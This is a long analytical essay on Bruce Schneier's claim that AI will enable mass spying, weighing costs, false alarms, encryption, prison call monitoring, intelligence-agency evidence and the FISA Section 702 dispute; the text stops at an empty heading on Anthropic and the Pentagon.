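# Bruce Schneier on how AI will enable mass spying

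## What Schneier argued

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security technologist who has written more than a dozen books. He lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. He helped the Guardian analyse some of the documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked in 2013.

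On 4 December 2023 the online magazine Slate published Schneier's essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. His thesis is that the internet made it cheap to record what everyone does, and that artificial intelligence will make it cheap to understand what everyone says. He posted the same text on his blog the next day as *AI and Mass Spying*. A version with 43 footnotes, *AI and Spying* (2026), followed in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The Slate essay is roughly a thousand words long and contains no data. Schneier argues by analogy from the mass surveillance that the internet has already enabled to the mass spying he expects AI to enable next.

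### Surveillance and spying

Schneier distinguishes spying, which means learning what a person says, from surveillance, which means recording what a person does. In his example, a private detective hired to spy on someone would bug the person's home or car, tap their phone and report their conversations. A detective hired for surveillance would report where the person went, whom they talked to, what they bought and what they did.

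In an interview with the security company Malwarebytes, *In conversation* (2024), Schneier related the distinction between surveillance and spying to the one between metadata and content. Surveillance collects metadata, or data about a communication, such as who called whom, when, for how long, and perhaps where both phones were. Spying collects the content, meaning the words themselves. Schneier said computers had no trouble with locations or with the "from" and "to" lines of an email, but could not interpret what people were saying to each other.

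Schneier first used the detective example ten years before the essay, to make a different point. When the Snowden documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, President Obama and others replied that it was only metadata. Schneier (2013) answered in *Metadata Equals Surveillance* that a detective's surveillance report consists entirely of metadata, so a government that collects metadata on a whole country is surveilling the whole country. He went further in a keynote adapted from his 2015 book *Data and Goliath*, which IEEE SSIT, an engineers' society concerned with the social effects of technology, later put online. He argued that the content of conversations can matter more when there is one target, but that for an entire population metadata is "far more meaningful, important, and useful".

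Schneier had good evidence that metadata is revealing. In a Stanford experiment he described, researchers examined the phone records of about 500 volunteers. One woman had a long early-morning call with her sister, made several calls to a local Planned Parenthood clinic two days later, and called the clinic again over the following weeks. Schneier inferred from the pattern that she had had an abortion, without knowing what anyone said on the calls.

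Schneier does not retract this in the 2023 essay, but he shifts the emphasis toward content. Metadata was so much more useful than content at the scale of a population presumably in part because nobody could read that much content. If software can read it, metadata is no longer necessarily more useful.

The line between spying and surveillance is less clear than the detective example suggests. Schneier counts what people read as surveillance data, but he conceded in the keynote that web searches could fit either category, since the NSA classes search terms as metadata because they are part of web addresses. He also does not always use the two terms consistently. "We build systems that spy on people in exchange for services," he told a Boston conference in 2014, referring to tracking he would now call surveillance, as Fahmida Rashid reported in *Surveillance is the Business Model of the Internet*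 (2014). Some overlap does not undermine the argument, which depends mainly on which material machines could already process and which they could not.

### From cheap recording to cheap listening

Following someone around used to take time and money. Now phones record locations, credit cards record purchases, apps record contacts and e-readers record reading. As storage and processing became cheaper, companies kept more of this data and found uses for it. Surveillance went from "manual and individual" to "bulk and mass", in Schneier's words.

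Here Schneier repeats a slogan he had used for a decade, that surveillance is the business model of the internet. He used it early on in a 2013 CNN essay, *"Stalker Economy" Here to Stay*, where he explained that the big websites depend on advertising and earn more from an advertisement the more personal and targeted it is. This business model explains how recording on this scale came about without any government ordering it. Schneier wrote that the NSA did not have to build its system from scratch, because it could get a copy of what companies were already collecting.

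Spying, by contrast, remained labor-intensive. Wiretaps and bugs are old, and companies such as the spyware maker NSO Group now help governments break into phones, but people still had to sort through the conversations. In the Malwarebytes interview, Schneier cited East Germany as an example of mass spying done by people, saying that "like 10 percent of the population spied on 90 percent".

That figure is much too high. The BStU, which keeps the files of the East German secret police (the Stasi), gives 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so the two groups made up less than 2 per cent of it. The article also reports a historian's count of 620,000 undercover informers over the state's whole existence, some of them in West Germany, but even that would be only about 4 per cent.

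If anything, the correction helps Schneier, because it shows how far even the most determined state fell short of listening to everyone. Listening to each resident talk for one hour a day would have taken the Stasi 16 million hours daily, or two million people working eight-hour shifts, about 22 times its full-time staff. The legal scholar Gregory Brazeal likewise argues in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020) that the Stasi could not afford a microphone in every home, let alone the people to listen and make use of what they heard.

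Before generative AI, computers did a little of this work, but crudely, by searching for keywords. Schneier's example is Chinese censorship of social media, which he calls coarse and easy to bypass. Writers can get past a keyword filter by replacing the forbidden word with a pun or a nickname, and the filter also blocks people who use the word innocently.

His claim that someone "still has to" sort through everything is a bit too strong, as his own earlier writing suggests. In *Metadata = Surveillance* (2014) he thought it likely that the NSA was already recording, transcribing and analysing phone calls, with people reading them only very occasionally. The Intercept (2015) reported, from the Snowden documents, that the agency widely used speech recognition to turn calls into text that analysts could search, if imperfectly. Thomas Drake, a voice-processing linguist who worked at the NSA until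 2008, described a big push after the September 2001 attacks to get something useful out of all the recorded speech. "There weren't enough ears," he said, in an article that ZNetwork reprinted. So machines were doing part of the listening long before 2023. People still had to work out what a conversation was about and whether it mattered, and Schneier expects AI to take over that work.

Schneier bases that expectation on AI's ability to summarise. Generative AI systems, chiefly large language models trained on text, can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, sort millions of conversations by topic and answer questions about text. He grants that they miss important things and get others wrong, but replies that people do too, and that AI tools, unlike people, "can be replicated by the millions" and get better every year.

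That reply depends mostly on the fact that software can be copied. A mediocre human listener is still only one listener, but anyone with a mediocre program and enough computers can run it on every conversation at once. Schneier does not discuss whether its mistakes would be tolerable at that scale. He concludes that "we are about to enter the era of mass spying", in which software listens to whole populations and summarises what they say.

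### What a searchable archive of conversations allows

Schneier also thinks that bulk storage changed the nature of surveillance, because it let investigators look back at people nobody was watching at the time and search without a suspect. They can find out where a person was last year, or which red sedans used a certain road last month. They can also search for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting.

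Stored conversations would allow the same kind of question about speech. Schneier's examples include who has discussed a topic in the past month, how the discussion changed, and whether anyone told a person to do something they later did. A podcast announcement, *Bruce Schneier Predicts a Future of AI-Powered Mass Spying* (2024), adds who started a rumour. One of his sample requests is for everyone "plotting a crime, or spreading a rumor, or planning to attend a political protest". Only the plot is plainly a matter for the police, but anyone who can use the system to find the plotters can also find the protesters by changing a few words in the request.

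Other queries would reveal relationships that nobody wrote down. A person who gives similar instructions to several others probably leads them, and tracing how those people pass the instructions on would show how the organisation is structured. A person's confidants are the people they tell secrets to. Queries would also show friendships and alliances as they form and break.

Schneier does not describe how such a system would work, but an example can show how it could. Suppose a dozen lorry drivers block a depot gate on a Friday, and the police can identify one of them, Anna. They want to know whose idea the blockade was. To answer that, the system must already hold the drivers' calls and messages from earlier in the week. Nobody knew then that Anna would matter, so it must hold everyone's. Speech recognition has turned the calls into text and labelled the speakers. A language model has then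 written a short summary of each conversation that records who was talking, what they talked about, and whether anyone asked or told anyone else to do something.

The police now ask who told Anna to go to the depot. The system searches her entries from before Friday for a request with that meaning, however it was worded. It finds that on Wednesday evening Ben told her to "park up by the gate with the rest of us", which a filter for the word "blockade" would have missed. The system repeats the search for Ben and finds that Carla had asked him on Tuesday. It finds no earlier request to Carla, so it reports her as the source. It then traces the requests forward from Carla. She asked three other people, each of them asked two or three more, and the resulting tree contains all twelve drivers along with several people who were asked but stayed at home.

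Metadata alone could not have produced this answer. Call records would show that Ben, Anna's sister and her employer all rang her that week, but not which of them mentioned the depot. The answer is still less certain than it looks, because someone could have put the idea to Carla in a café, away from any microphone. She would then be only the first person on record, and the system could not detect the earlier conversation.

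### What the conclusion needs

Schneier does not list his premises. There are at least three, and a reader could accept any one of them while doubting the others.

Schneier's argument assumes that somebody captures conversations in a form that software can read. He mostly asserts this ("All the data will be saved") and points to the spread of microphones, though he admits that voice assistants do not yet save the conversations around them. He also assumes that the processing is cheap and accurate enough to be worth doing on everybody's conversations. He argues for this assumption most directly, citing what AI could already do in 2023 and how fast it was improving.

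Schneier's remaining premise is that those who can spy in this way will. Asked in the Malwarebytes interview who would engage in mass spying, he answered "everybody who can", explaining that powerful institutions do what magnifies their power. He did not expect private individuals to gain much, because they have no access to bulk data. He could point a camera at his own street, for example, but could not get at his neighbours' email. In the essay, he supports the premise by pointing to surveillance, which governments and companies took up once it became cheap and which, he says, nobody has done anything to limit. He allows that laws could prohibit mass spying, so this forecast about behaviour could turn out wrong even if the technology does everything he expects.

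Schneier's capture premise does not account for encryption, which his essay never mentions. Several popular messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company carrying the message cannot read it. The interviewer, David Ruiz, came close to raising this when he suggested that people might reassure themselves that Apple cannot look at their iMessages. Schneier replied, "I think it's all economics," and went on to talk about Gmail and Zoom. That is a fair answer about a company that could read its users' conversations and has so far chosen not to, but it does not address a company that has no means of reading them.

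The omission weakens the essay's central analogy. Encryption hides content but leaves much of the metadata exposed, because a network needs an address to deliver a message. Mass surveillance could therefore grow alongside encryption in a way that mass spying cannot. Spyware like NSO Group's can get around encryption by reading messages on the phone itself, and a microphone in the room can pick up unencrypted speech. But spyware has to infect each phone separately, so it falls far short of capturing "everything about what everybody is talking about".

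### The 2026 version

The law-journal text follows the original closely, often word for word. Schneier added a reference to CALEA, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, a US law that requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap them. As an example of surveillance by query, he also added a search for phones that are near a particular phone more often than usual, which may mean that someone is tailing its owner. He had already used this example in 2014, when he took it from a Washington Post story about the NSA's collection of phone locations. The passage on governments, which was in the middle of the Slate text, now comes at the end.

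Brazeal's article is a source for the claim about human labour, and it supports the history well. However, Brazeal blames the difficulty of storing and using information as well as the cost of labour, and he is writing about all kinds of state monitoring, not just listening.

The other footnotes vary in quality. One of the better ones cites a Google Cloud list of customers, which gives a commercial example of the sorting step Schneier describes: a car company feeds passengers' conversations to Google's Gemini model, which sorts them by content and raises alerts about risky situations. The note on Chinese keyword censorship, however, cites a consumer guide to privacy policies. The notes for the statements that spying will make social control worse and that corporations will spy on people cite the Slate essay itself.

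Schneier slightly revised his premise about capture between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he wrote that all the data "will be saved" and would all be searchable. In the 2026 text he drops the claim that it will all be saved and writes that AI will make "vast troves of previously unprocessable data" searchable and understandable. This is easier to defend, since it covers only conversations that somebody has already stored. He gives no reason for the change and still does not mention encryption. He also still describes the era of mass spying as one that "we are about to enter", more than two years after the Slate essay.

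## How the essay was received, and the doubts about feasibility

Most of the early reactions agreed with Schneier. Ars Technica covered the essay the same week in *We Are About to Enter the Era of Mass Spying* (2023). It added that AI shifts spying from observing people's actions to interpreting their intentions, partly through sentiment analysis, which classifies the mood of a text. It also cited AI assistants such as Copilot, which Microsoft was building into Windows. Copilot relied on remote servers, so users' private data would leave their machines for analysis.

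The point about assistants fills a gap by explaining how private writing could reach a company in readable form without anybody planting a microphone. The point about intent is weaker, because software can label a message as angry but is much less reliable at inferring that the writer plans to act on that anger.

Ben Werdmuller, a technologist and blogger, found the argument "very compelling" because governments generally do whatever they are able to do. Schneier's argument already rests on that premise, so Werdmuller's endorsement adds little support to it. Most of the comments under the essay on Schneier's blog agreed gloomily. A reader called postscript asked who would pay to store all that data and run AI over it. Another, R.E., partly answered this by saying that technology companies have already paid for much of the infrastructure for their ordinary business. Chris Becke argued that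 governments have a reason to restrict corporate spying and play down their own, because people who feel protected are careless, and the state's secret programmes then collect better data.

The distinction between surveillance and spying reappeared in March 2026 in *The age of spying*, an article by Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026) in the online magazine The Argument. The article discusses the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic and asks how different AI surveillance would be from what Americans already live with. Yank-Jacobs credits the distinction to Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, who had attributed it to Schneier in *On the Grid*, an essay for The Drift. This reuse suggests that people find the distinction useful, but it is not evidence that Schneier's Slate essay influenced the Pentagon dispute.

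Later writers defined spying more broadly than Schneier, who defined it by its material, the words people say. Hitzig extends it to what they think and feel, and Yank-Jacobs treats collecting data as surveillance and successfully interpreting it as spying, whatever the data are. One of Yank-Jacobs's examples is a working paper in which researchers used AI to guess the personalities of almost 100,000 business-school graduates from their headshots. Under Yank-Jacobs's definition, software that makes sense of card payments and GPS tracks is spying, while under Schneier's it is only doing surveillance better. The broader definition makes Schneier's forecast much easier to fulfil, because analysts were drawing conclusions from such records long before 2023.

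Hitzig also questions Schneier's assumption that private individuals would gain little because they lack bulk data. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had launched an AI search tool for recorded footage, and Hitzig imagines someone asking it what their partner did while they were out. One household's recordings may cover much of the partner's life, even though they are not bulk data.

### The sceptical case

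Stephen E. Arnold, who writes about search and intelligence software, published a rebuttal two days after the Slate essay, in ArnoldIT's *How about Fear and Paranoia to Advance an Agenda?* (2023). Arnold argued that investigators know such software produces nonsense along with good results and will keep verifying its output. He also argued that nobody will process "all" the data, and that a vendor of police software will instead work on a particular collection that seems related to an investigation. Computing costs money, he wrote, and so do the people who check whether the software's output is false. Arnold added that the attack of October 2023 surprised Israel despite its intelligence services and all the security software on the market.

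Much of the post mocks Schneier for exploiting fear, but its objections are better than its tone. Together they make a fairly strong case that AI greatly reduces the work of the initial listening, which Schneier's essay is mainly about, but that somebody must still collect the conversations beforehand and check the results afterwards.

Other readers thought the prediction had already come true. A commenter called vas pup described it as *1984* on steroids, "which we do already have today".

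### Recording a whole country

The historical record counts against Arnold's view on mobile phone calls. The Intercept's *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* (2014) reported, from the Snowden documents, that the NSA was recording virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas, a country of fewer than 400,000 people, and keeping the audio for up to a month. The programme, code-named SOMALGET, also covered a second country that The Intercept did not name. The agency appears to have gained access through equipment meant for lawful wiretaps on individual lines, without telling the host governments. In an internal glossary, the NSA put the system's load at over 100 million call events a day.

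An NSA official explained in a May 2012 memo how analysts used the recordings. The system forwarded metadata on every call immediately and kept the audio for nominally 30 days, depending on disk space and power. Analysts looked for suspicious patterns in the metadata. For example, smugglers liked prepaid calling cards, so analysts concentrated on ranges of newly activated numbers. When analysts found a pattern, they could retrieve the matching calls, including those made before anyone suspected the callers.

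Schneier's idea of searching backwards in time already applied to speech eleven years before the essay, but people listened only to the calls that metadata led them to. The NSA had captured the Bahamas' conversations but had no way of knowing what most of them were about.

The NSA's speech tools could do part of this. The Intercept reported that the first, RHINEHART, dates from 2004 and let analysts search months of past calls for words such as "detonator". The agency then built VoiceRT, which it introduced in Baghdad, to index a million recordings a day. That is about one per cent of the call events SOMALGET handled daily, though the two figures come from different years and a call event may not be a conversation. By 2013 the NSA was replacing VoiceRT with a system that could also transcribe both sides of a conversation.

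The Intercept announced an "era of bulk listening" in May 2015, and *The NSA's Voice-to-Text Capabilities* (Schneier, 2015) linked to the article that month. Speech-to-text tools still handled conversation poorly. Dan Kaufman, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told The Intercept that transcribing phone conversations was "super hard" because people talk so informally. Readers who said that mass spying already existed were therefore only partly right about listening, although mass recording was already happening in at least two countries.

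### What the listening would cost

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch 100 million cameras. AI companies charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word or a small part of an image. Patel assumed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would then produce 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 billion tokens a year, which would cost about $315 to process. The total for 100 million cameras would be about $31.5 billion a year.

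Speech is far cheaper to process. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk is 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, which a model can process for 0.12 cents at Patel's price. Processing 16 million hours of speech a day, which would have occupied two million Stasi officers, would cost about $19,000 a day. If each of 340 million Americans talked for an hour a day, processing the transcripts once would cost around $150 million a year.

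Producing those transcripts would add about $1.2 billion a year to the American total for every cent it costs per hour of talk, so this step could easily cost more than the reading. Emails and text messages do not need transcription.

Storage is less of an obstacle than postscript suggested. At 13 kilobits a second, the rate of the original digital mobile standard, an hour of audio takes about 6 megabytes, while its transcript takes around 50 kilobytes. A year of American talk would fill more than 700 petabytes as audio and about 7 as text. A government could save most of that space by deleting the audio, but nobody could then check a doubtful transcript against the recording.

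These prices are also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to Patel's cameras, the bill would fall to about $2.4 billion after one year and below $200 million after two. It may not apply, because Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the trend on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, none of which involves understanding unclear speech on a phone call. The figure also describes a fixed level of ability, while the newest models can cost more to run, but that matters little here because models could already summarise a conversation in 2023.

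Arnold was right that the cost of a working system includes software, infrastructure and staff as well as tokens. The sheriff's office in Suffolk County, New York, asked the federal government for $700,000 for software to monitor jail phone calls, according to BusinessLIVE's *AI is just a phone call away in US prisons* (2021). The system scanned up to 600,000 minutes a month. If the money covered one year at that rate, it came to almost $6 per hour of talk, nearly 5,000 times Patel's price for reading alone. Cook County, Illinois, considered the same product and decided it was too expensive. Models have become much cheaper since then, but the other costs still count.

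### False alarms

Suffolk County also provides some evidence about accuracy, though it predates large language models. Its system, Verus, searched calls for keywords and used Amazon's speech recognition to transcribe those it flagged. Between April 2019 and May 2020 it monitored more than 2.5 million calls, which led to 96 "actionable intelligence reports", or about one for every 26,000 calls.

Suppose exactly 96 of the 2.5 million calls were worth acting on. (The true number is unknown, since a report may draw on several calls and the system surely missed some.) A detector much better than the keyword search might catch 99 per cent of the relevant calls and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the others. It would find 95 of the 96, but it would also produce about 25,000 false positives, so roughly one flag in 264 would be correct.

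A jail could handle this. The calls averaged about three minutes at most, so one person could listen to all 25,000 in around eight months. But if each of a country's 340 million people had one such conversation a day, the same detector would raise 3.4 million false alarms daily, and listening to them would take more than 21,000 people working full time. Real plots are presumably also much rarer than one call in 26,000. These figures illustrate Arnold's point that AI removes the human labour of listening but brings it back in verification.

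One reply is that a second, more careful model could examine the flagged calls first. If its mistakes were as rare as the first model's and unrelated to them, it would cut the 25,000 false alarms to about 250. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because if one model wrongly flags a joke about a bomb, another may well do the same.

The problem is much smaller in searches for common subjects. Suppose that callers discuss a protest in 2 per cent of the calls, or 50,000, and that the detector is just as accurate.

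| Search | Relevant calls | Found | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls worth acting on | 96 | 95 | 25,000 | 0.4% |
| Calls about a protest | 50,000 | 49,500 | 24,500 | 67% |

Finding talk of a protest is also easier than finding a criminal plot, because plotters have reason to disguise their plans, while people discussing a protest usually mention it. An official gauging support for a protest can also tolerate errors that would ruin a criminal investigation. The arithmetic therefore undermines the most defensible use of mass spying, finding the rare plotter, but does little to prevent its use against dissent.

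The jails' own records show that officials in Suffolk County searched prisoners' calls for "mara", which can mean a gang or just a group of friends. They also circulated a report on a call in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was covering up a Covid outbreak and talked about contacting the media. In Calhoun County, Alabama, the authorities looked for calls in which prisoners praised the jail's cleanliness, hoping to use them to fight lawsuits. Techdirt's *AI Surveillance Of Prison Calls Scooping Up Millions Of Conversations* described this as mission creep with few results. Suffolk County's undersheriff, Kevin Catalina, said that the system had prevented suicides and helped solve violent crimes. Both could be right, since the system could have produced a few valuable finds while officials also used it to listen to many calls for other purposes.

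The prison telephone company Securus has since moved from keywords to a large language model. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* (2025), it began building AI tools in 2023 and trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. By December 2025 it had spent about a year piloting a broader model at sites it would not name. The tool can analyse video calls, texts and emails as well as phone calls, and human agents decide how to respond to what it flags. Scripps News reported that it works in real time and that the company's president, Kevin Elder, said it can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

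That is a much more ambitious task than finding a word, and false alarms are hard to rule out. Securus says its system has helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, according to Business of Tech (2025). None of these accounts includes an error rate or the number of calls per useful report, so we can't tell whether the new model does better than Suffolk County's rate of one in 26,000.

In October 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to let prison phone companies pass the cost of recording and monitoring calls on to prisoners, and raised one cap on call prices from 6 to 11 cents a minute. An hour's call at 11 cents a minute costs $6.60, while Patel's figure for having a model read it is a tenth of a cent.

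### Getting at the words

Prisons are the easiest case, because the authorities control the phones and can record every call. Elsewhere, somebody must first obtain the words in readable form. Schneier told David Ruiz in the Malwarebytes interview that it is "all economics". That is true of Gmail and of ordinary phone calls, which phone networks carry in a form that can be recorded, but not of end-to-end encrypted messages, however cheap AI becomes.

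Encryption of this kind works best against bulk collection from the network. In the Bahamas, the NSA copied calls from a link between the mobile masts and the core of the network, where everybody's calls passed in usable form. If the callers had used an encrypted app, the same tap would have produced unintelligible data and some metadata. Dan Froomkin, who wrote The Intercept's article on the NSA's speech tools, recommended "really solid, unbreakable encryption" as the remedy in Democracy Now!'s *Snowden Docs* (2015).

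End-to-end encryption does not protect ordinary phone calls, text messages, most emails or speech in a room. Trevor Timm of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told The Intercept (2018) that devices from televisions to headphones could pick up voices, and that governments know ways to hack into phones and switch on their microphones.

Hacking phones one at a time is still an impractical way to spy on a whole population, even if AI makes it cheaper to analyse the messages collected. AI assistants might make spying on that scale practical, for the reason Ars Technica gave in 2023. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an encrypted chat and the assistant sends the text to a server, the company running the server receives words that the messaging company cannot read. An assistant on most people's phones could collect such text from all of them without breaking into any device.

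## Whether governments will spy on everyone

Schneier wrote little about governments in the Slate essay. He wrote that they already use mass surveillance and that "they will engage in mass spying as well" because it magnifies their power, the same reason he gives for all powerful institutions. In the Malwarebytes interview, he said that East Germany and the Soviet Union give some idea of how a dictatorship listens to its people, but that nobody knows what mass spying by a democratic government would be like.

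He has since sounded more confident. In The Register's *Nearly 10 Years After Data and Goliath* (2025), he said that the NSA and its counterparts abroad still carry out bulk surveillance "to the extent of their abilities". If he is right, and if AI lets them understand conversations in bulk, they will presumably do that too. By July 2026 he was writing that AI now automates the work of the human analysts whom spying used to require.

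Schneier predicts that governments will spy on everyone because they have the motive and the means. This is a fairly good inference, since the NSA recorded nearly every mobile call in the Bahamas when it had the chance, but it is not a documented case of mass spying. His 2026 essay gives the examples of cameras, facial recognition and the monitoring of social media accounts, none of which requires access to private conversations.

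### Chilling effects

Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney wrote the essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* for the Guardian. It is about the chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching. They compare the coming AI surveillance systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule. Such a system would detect someone dropping litter, recognise their face, add the offence to their government record and fine them immediately.

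Schneier and Penney expect people who live under mass spying to censor themselves and avoid anything that might count against them. They argue that surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority strengthen this effect, and that AI combines all four. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle has described the same effect as a benefit, saying that citizens "will be on their best behavior".

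Schneier and Penney worry most that mass spying could stop society's moral views from changing. Same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were once illegal, and most people thought them immoral. Later, many people saw nothing wrong with them even though they were still illegal, and the law changed only after that. This shift in opinion depended on people who broke the law, mostly got away with it, and let others see that it did no harm. If a system punished every offence, or merely convinced people that it would, few would take the risk, and the majority would have little reason to reconsider.

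The essay goes too far in calling social progress "impossible" under such conditions. Gay Americans built a movement while police raided their bars and the FBI kept files on their organisations. Strict enforcement can also turn people against a law, because it catches many who thought the law was meant for others. But those activists relied on private conversations that the police mostly could not hear, and mass spying would remove that protection.

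Penney tested part of the argument in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He compared monthly page views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013. Views immediately fell by roughly a fifth or more, and their upward trend turned downward. This is decent evidence that news of surveillance discouraged people from lawful reading.

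The study cannot show what AI would add. It measures reading, while Schneier's prediction is about speech, and page counts do not show who stayed away or why. Some of the fall may reflect fading interest after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. The NSA had been collecting data for years before June 2013, but readers could hardly react to programmes they had not heard of. People hold back when they believe someone is watching. So a government that wants conformity has to let people know about its surveillance, while one that wants to analyse candid conversations has good reason to keep it secret.

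### What governments are known to do

Public evidence about intelligence agencies is mostly indirect. In November 2026, the London-based campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study focused on Britain. The study concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably gauge sentiment, map relationships, track movement and pick out targets. The group had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement requests and officials' public statements.

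In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies were using AI for tasks including summarisation, the ability Schneier expects to enable mass spying. But they did not say whether the software was summarising foreign newspapers or intercepted calls.

The closest documented match to Schneier's prediction is an Israeli army project. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The conversations were in spoken Arabic, which models trained on written Arabic handled badly. The unit wanted a tool that could answer questions about the people it was monitoring. The reporters could not establish whether the model was in use yet.

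In August 2025 the same outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud servers to store recordings of huge numbers of ordinary Palestinians' calls. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the following month. Together the two reports describe an army that had recorded a population's calls and was building software to interpret them. The circumstances are unusual, though, because Israel controls much of the infrastructure that carries Palestinian calls. In that respect the case is somewhat like the American jails.

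Most of the Chinese evidence concerns public posts. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with the code of a monitoring tool. The users said the tool scanned posts on X, Facebook and other platforms for calls to protest against China's human-rights record and reported them to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI described another user who wanted help planning a system to track Uyghurs by comparing travel bookings with police records, which would be surveillance in Schneier's sense. OpenAI could see the users' requests but not whether the systems worked.

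TechCrunch reported in March 2025 on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive material. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. A model trained this way can recognise a forbidden subject even when the text contains no forbidden words, so it would remove the weakness in keyword censorship that Schneier pointed out in 2023.

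The United States has also used AI to read social media posts. Privacy International cites a reported programme from early 2025, "Catch and Revoke", for reviewing the accounts of foreign students with visas. Authorities have clearly begun using AI to read what people publish, but the evidence that they use it on the private conversations of a whole population is much weaker, and outside Israel it is mainly hints.

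### How a language model gets round US privacy rules

American agencies already store very large numbers of conversations, which they collect mainly under two authorities. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them require US communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies pick particular targets, and also collect whatever Americans say to those targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

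Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work, allows bulk collection overseas without a particular target or a judge's supervision. The Bahamas recordings are an example.

Agencies must follow "minimisation" rules, which are meant to limit what they do with any Americans' communications they pick up. In July 2026 the legal website Just Security published *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, which describes how language models weaken three of these rules.

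Agencies should delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised intelligence purpose. In practice, staff could write only so many justifications, which limited how much agencies kept. A model can go through the whole collection and draft a plausible justification for each item, leaving the official to sign them in bulk. Analysts may also mark more material as valuable in case a model someday finds a connection in it. Agencies would then delete much less, even with the five-year limit still in place.

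Agencies also mask identities by replacing Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request. A model may be able to work out the name. If one report describes USP1 as a dentist in Ohio and another mentions the same person's trip to Ankara, a model whose data includes a dentist who made that trip can supply the name. Nobody has then asked the agency for the name, so there may be no record of the unmasking.

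The rule on querying matters most for Schneier's argument. Section 702 restricts searches for Americans, but the restriction applies when an analyst enters a term that identifies one, such as a name or an email address. The system records the term so auditors can check it later. A language model searches by meaning and does not need such a term.

Suppose an American called Dana writes to a foreign campaigner whom the NSA is targeting, and offers to "bring the usual crowd to the embassy on Saturday". Searching for Dana's name would trigger the rule, but an analyst who asked the model who was organising Saturday's demonstration would get her name without typing it. To find her, the model has to be able to search everybody's messages. Just Security concludes that a model with access to all Americans can get around limits on access to particular ones.

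This also makes the official statistics less reassuring. The FBI's published count of searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but analysts could find people like Dana as often as they liked without adding to a count based on search terms.

The court that oversees Section 702 found that FBI personnel had committed "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules, including searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. The evidence about AI is weaker. If the court has examined the use of language models on this data, its analysis is classified, so Just Security can explain what the models would make possible but not what agencies do with them.

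The weakness is also in how the rules are written, so lawmakers could fix it. Software can log every message a model opens, and Congress could apply the restriction whenever an American's words appear in the results. Checking the model's judgment would be harder. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, investigators may never know whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

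### The fight over Section 702

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218 the day before, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Democrats refused to renew the law while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to President Trump, was acting Director of National Intelligence.

The collection continued despite the lapse. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the oversight court approves the programme for a year at a time and last approved it in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

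Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress sits in January, perhaps by attaching it to the annual defence bill. They argue that delay endangers troops and people at home. The government says over 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warning that if Congress waits, "it's going to be a very different 702". As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

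Opponents, including Senator Ron Wyden and more than 25 civil-society groups, want agencies to get a warrant before they search for Americans' communications. This would put a real limit on officials who look up a particular person. It might also cover a search like the one that found Dana, depending on how Congress defines a search. Even a strong version would not protect foreigners, so most of the world's population would remain open to mass spying by the United States.

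### Anthropic and the Pentagon

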